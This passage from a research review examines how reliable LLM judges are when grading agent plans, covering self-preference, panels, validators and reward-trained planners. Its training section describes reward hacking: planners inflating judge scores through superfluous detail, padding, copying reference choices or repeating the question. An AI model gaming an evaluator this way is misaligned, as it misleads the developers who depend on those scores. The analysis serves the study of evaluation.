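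Developers can check a judge for self-preference by inserting known faults, such as a wrong placeholder or an unsuitable tool, into sound plans from every planner. An unbiased judge should miss these faults equally often, whichever model wrote the plan. This check needs few human labels, but it can't detect faults that the judge and planner share, because the developer chooses which faults to insert.

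### Panels and shared errors

A panel combines several judges' verdicts, often by majority vote, so that one judge's bias counts for less. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 40% of its own faulty plans and 20% of other planners', while two unrelated judges wrongly pass 20% of all faulty plans. If their errors are independent, a majority of the three passes 16.8% of the first judge's faulty plans and 10.4% of other planners'. Both error rates are lower, and the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.6. Replacing the first judge with a third unrelated one would lower the ratio to 1.

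Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges, one from each family. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's output fell from 20.2 with GPT-5 as the judge to 4.2 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 1.8 to 1.3. The reductions on IFEval were small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so when the panel passed one of GPT-5's failed plans, at least two judges from other families must have approved it. Some of the remaining 4.2 is therefore probably due to mistakes that are hard for any judge to find, rather than to self-preference.

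What makes a good panel is less clear. Pombal and colleagues credit accurate judges most, followed by a variety of model families. In their analysis, groups with more accurate judges had higher average ratios. But this doesn't test their claim about panels, because the analysis predicts the average of the judges' individual ratios instead of the ratio for the panel's combined verdict.

Panels are limited mainly because their judges make many of the same errors. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that every model had failed, the five judges agreed more than expected by chance, with an alpha of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. The correct verdict was always "fail", so this agreement means that several judges tended to wrongly pass the same outputs.

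*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found an even stronger overlap between judges of different designs. Jev, a decision model, gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the verdicts from three language-model judges repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated those errors too. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters, but a panel of judges can't correct those either.

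Disagreement within a panel still helps identify doubtful verdicts. On IFEval, removing the criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference. For plans, a developer could instead have a person review the cases on which judges disagree, along with a random sample of unanimous verdicts, since disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes.

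## Whether a good verdict predicts a plan that works

Nathan and colleagues checked both evaluators against people who had read the plans but not run them. These people miss the same run-time failures as the judge. When both wrongly expect a step to work, their shared mistake counts as agreement in the validation test. For example, step 3 of the refund reference plan uses T2S to find what customers are most unhappy about. Nobody can tell from the plan whether the call-driver data will give a useful answer, because that depends on what is in the database.

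### The Observe.AI end-to-end test

Nathan and colleagues also ran some plans and compared the final answers from three systems. The first is the company's existing system, which answers queries without an explicit plan. The second is a newer system running the human-checked reference plans, and the third is the same system running plans written by a language model. All three use the same T2S and RAG tools.

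An in-house judge model scored each answer on validity, relevance to the query, completeness and lack of padding. A fixed rule then discarded invalid or off-topic answers and picked the most complete of the rest, breaking ties in favor of the answer with less padding. People reviewed about 30% of these decisions and corrected some. The table shows how often each system won or tied for first.

| Queries | No plan | Reference plans | Model-written plans |
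|---|---|---|---|
| Test queries written by GPT-4o | 42.75% | 58.7% | 33.33% |
| Queries from live use | 50.94% | No reference plans exist | 66.04% |

The paper reports 200 and 100 queries, but the percentages fit totals of 138 and 53. With those totals, readers can work out the results for each pair of systems.

| Comparison | First did better | Second did better | Shared the win | Neither won |
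|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference plans and model-written plans | 58 | 23 | 23 | 34 |
| Reference plans and no plan | 66 | 44 | 15 | 13 |
| No plan and model-written plans | 49 | 36 | 10 | 43 |
| Model-written plans and no plan (live queries) | 23 | 15 | 12 | 3 |

The first row is the strongest result because a split of 58 to 23 is far too uneven to be chance and the two systems differ only in their plans. The reference plans therefore very probably caused the better answers. The comparisons with the existing system are harder to interpret because the software around the plan changes too. The last two rows also point in opposite directions, and chance could easily explain either. The claim that model-written plans beat no plan on live queries is based on 23 wins against 15.

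These results support a positive correlation between plan quality and answer quality less strongly than Nathan and colleagues suggest. They compared two sources of plans, and one of them, the reference plans, matches the reference perfectly by definition. Any evaluator that scored reference plans above model-written ones would fit the result equally well, so the test can't show whether the one-shot or the metric-wise evaluator is the better predictor. Nathan and colleagues also don't name the model that wrote the plans or publish each plan's score alongside the result for its answer.

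The reference plan's answer was neither the best nor tied for best on 57 of the 138 queries, and on 23 of those the model-written plan did better. Some of these results may be the judge's mistakes. But if a different plan did give a better answer, the one-shot evaluator would have marked it down for differing from the reference.

The judge of the answers was nearly as reliable as a person. On 80 queries, it matched the final human choice 80% of the time (kappa 0.65), while two annotators agreed with each other 82.5% of the time (kappa 0.69). However, both the judge and the people were reading answers instead of plans, and an answer can read well and still be wrong. For example, a summary produced by the refund draft might not show that it covered the wrong conversations.

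A more direct test would run several planners' plans for each query, have people compare the answers without knowing which plan produced them, and check whether the higher-scoring plan gave the better answer. Comparing plans for the same query matters because a hard query can lead to both low-scoring plans and poor answers, which would make scores correlate with answer quality even if they couldn't tell one plan from another. Pairs on which the two evaluators disagree would be the most informative.

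### Judged quality and task success

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* reports the plan-by-plan comparison that the Observe.AI test lacks, though for a very different kind of task. The agents worked on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating a tomato and putting it in the garbage can. Before checking whether the agents succeeded, the researchers had a judge, Gemma 4 26B, score each initial plan from 0 to 3 without showing it what the agent did. The scoring follows a rubric from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025).

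The study tested five ways of using a plan. The table gives the average plan score and the share of tasks completed for two of its models.

| How the agent used its plan | DeepSeek-V4: score | DeepSeek-V4: success | Qwen3.6: score | Qwen3.6: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept it in the prompt and chose each action freely | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |
| Followed it without revision | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
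| Revised it after each step | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Split it into subgoals for separate workers | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Tried several plans and kept the best attempt | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |

For both models, the plans with the lowest scores had the highest success rate. This is partly because the method that produced them gets several attempts at each task. But the scores were also poor predictors within each method. The study reports 20 correlations between a plan's score and success on the task, two for each combination of method and model. They range from −0.061 to 0.181 and average 0.03, and 11 are negative. Even the largest would explain only about 3% of the variation in success.

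One reason is that agents often ignored their plans. When the plan was only text in the prompt, agents carried out its steps in order in 22% to 27% of attempts, depending on the model. The figure was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps and 5% to 21% for plans of six or seven. (A rule-based program made these decisions. It agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but that wasn't very well, with kappas of 0.31 to 0.35.)

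The correlations were also close to zero, from −0.031 to 0.095, when software made the agent follow a fixed plan, so ignored plans can't be the whole explanation. Those agents completed the entire plan on only 54% to 59% of tasks, partly because the number of actions was limited. The judge also lacked information that decided the outcome. In one example from the study, the agent has no information about whether the tomato is in the fridge or on the countertop, so a sensible plan that starts at the fridge can still fail.

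The scores averaged around 2.8 out of 3, so most plans must have received full marks. Identical scores can't predict different outcomes, which made a strong correlation unlikely. Qwen's lowest-scoring set of plans, which averaged 1.94, had the two highest correlations, 0.158 and 0.181.

An Observe.AI score could predict success better than this because the company's software runs the steps it is given, the planner has information about which tools and data are available, and the judge has a reference plan. Nobody has published the correlation between these scores and success, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

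Other studies also find a loose connection between plans and results. *The Default Trap* (2026) compared tool-using agents given no plan with agents given one of two plans. In one group of retail tasks, the plans almost completely determined which information the agent looked up first but did not improve success, which fell slightly from 80.0% without a plan to 77.8% and 75.6% with the two plans. Across 18 such comparisons, the change in success rate ranged from a loss of 19.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

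*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* reports that carrying out steps on a website was a bigger obstacle than planning them. Letting the agent revise its plan once, after seeing what had gone wrong, substantially improved task success but made the plans less like the human ones. The share of human steps matched perfectly fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in English, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL, a formal planning language. An evaluator that graded closeness to the human plan would have scored the revised plans lower even though they led to more success. Some of the drop may come from agents leaving out steps they had already completed.

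### Judges and exact validators

In formal planning, a program can decide whether a plan is correct. A PDDL model lists each action's preconditions, which must be true before the action, and what the action changes. According to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), a plan is valid only if every action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the final state meets the goal. The standard program for this check is VAL. It also identifies the first action whose preconditions fail (*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, 2026).

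Suppose block C is on block A, and the goal is to put A on block B. The plan is to pick up A and place it on B. A block can be picked up only if nothing is on it, so VAL rejects the plan at the first action. If the plan begins by moving C to the table, VAL updates its record of where the blocks are, finds that A is now free and continues. A language-model judge has to keep track of the same changes as it reads, which becomes harder as the plan gets longer.

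No published study seems to have tested how often a plan judge agrees with VAL. The closest evidence concerns consistency. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, GPT-5-mini compared plans with correct answers written in English, and the researchers repeated the comparison three times on the same results. For plans that GPT-5.4 wrote without planning software, the measured success rate varied by an average of 6.8 percentage points across seven tasks, and by 12 points on one task about scheduling meetings. VAL would have given the same verdicts every time. The judge's verdicts didn't vary on three tasks where planning software had produced a correct plan for every problem, so the judge may be least consistent when some of the plans are wrong.

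The same study found errors in the answers the judge had to use. Some calendar problems had several valid solutions but listed only one as correct. A validator avoids this problem because it checks the plan against the rules instead of comparing it with an answer.

VAL couldn't grade the refund plan, because no formal model describes what RAG will find in a set of transcripts. A developer could still use formal problems to test a judge. A program can produce thousands of valid and invalid plans, translate them into English and compare the judge's verdicts with VAL's. This would show how the judge's error rate changes with plan length without human labels, but not whether the judge can accurately judge steps that use T2S and RAG.

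### Using verdicts to revise a plan

A judge's comments can also guide revisions, as in the GPT-4o loop that revised the test references. To measure how much the loop improves plans, Nathan and colleagues used the one-shot evaluator to grade Nova Lite's plans before and after revision.

| Grade | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely Good | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Very Good | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Good | 20.8% | 16.8% |
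| Acceptable | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Bad | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Very Bad | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Extremely Bad | 5.6% | 4.6% |

On balance, the loop made passable plans very good but hardly helped the worst ones. The share of plans in the top two grades rose from 13.6% to 22.8%, while the share graded "Bad" or worse fell only from 52.4% to 50.8%. The paper lists 500 plans, but its counts, like its A+ rates, fit 197 plans scaled up to 500. If the counts were scaled, the number of plans in the top two grades rose from 27 to 45, and the number graded "Bad" or worse fell from 103 to 100.

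Most of the gain came from objective queries, where the share in the top two grades rose from about 6% to 20%. For subjective queries it rose from 21% to 25%.

The loop's design may explain why the worst plans stayed bad. The module that tags faults isn't given the query, so it can find a misplaced filter but not a plan that answers the wrong question. Its tags also matched the human ones for only 336 of 400 steps (84%) on the validation queries. If errors are independent, the module tags every step of a four-step plan correctly only about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). Each wrong tag can leave a fault in place or damage a good step.

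Even the modest gain may overstate the improvement, because people made the reference plans by editing the output of the same kind of loop. The researchers also did not run the plans before and after revision, so the table shows that the plans moved closer to the references but not whether they gave better answers.

### Training a planner on a judge's scores

Developers can train a planner with the judge's verdict as the reward. The planner then learns whatever raises its score, including behaviors that don't improve its plans.

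Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each. The planner, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, saw only the goal. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model that also saw the criteria. It listed the faults in the part of the plan that dealt with each criterion, and the plan met the criterion only if the list was empty. The reward was

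reward = criteria met / all criteria − format penalty

The penalty was 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required markers, and 0 otherwise. In early experiments without a length limit, training made the plans much longer.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time overall, but their answers to narrower questions varied.

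| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would probably lead to better research results? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

Training therefore improved the plans, in the experts' judgment. But the trained model lost on the two questions most closely related to whether someone could carry out the plan. The experts were also only predicting the results, since nobody did the research.

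The reward stopped tracking quality after about 120 training steps, when scores from the planner's own judge kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Later plans contained more superfluous details, which may have inflated the weaker judge's scores. On efficient use of money and effort, the weaker judge's scores rose while Claude's fell. Goel and colleagues used the planner from step 100 for their main results.

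A stronger judge can help flag bad plans, but when three leading models voted on which plan was better, their majority choice agreed only weakly with that of the experts (kappa = 0.297). Averages over many plans were more informative than any single verdict.

Another of their experiments shows how a plan can score well for its written detail. Goel and colleagues raised the share of criteria met by a smaller model's plans from 12.0% to 29.7%, as judged by Claude. Summaries of how the papers' authors had solved the problems met only 24.1%. The untested plans thus outscored descriptions of completed research, mainly because the summaries were vague and left out important details.

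A planner may also be able to earn points by repeating the question. In an example from the same study, the goal asks for a "fully automated" method, and one of the criteria is that the method must be fully automated. Requiring a specific, well-justified plan makes it harder to pass by repeating the phrase, but a lenient judge might still accept the repetition. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overlap by drawing the question from a paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments. It reports that 3.7% of its criteria leak into the question, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing data sets.

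The Observe.AI evaluators would offer a planner different shortcuts: padding for the metric-wise total and, for the one-shot grade, copying the references' arbitrary choices.

Where a formal model exists, developers can train a planner without a language model as judge. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's verdict as the training reward, so persuasive wording can't raise the reward. For planners that search customer data, the nearest equivalent is to run a sample of plans at regular intervals during training and have people check the answers against the records. If the judge's scores keep rising but the answers don't become more accurate, further training on those scores is probably only teaching the planner to score well with the judge.
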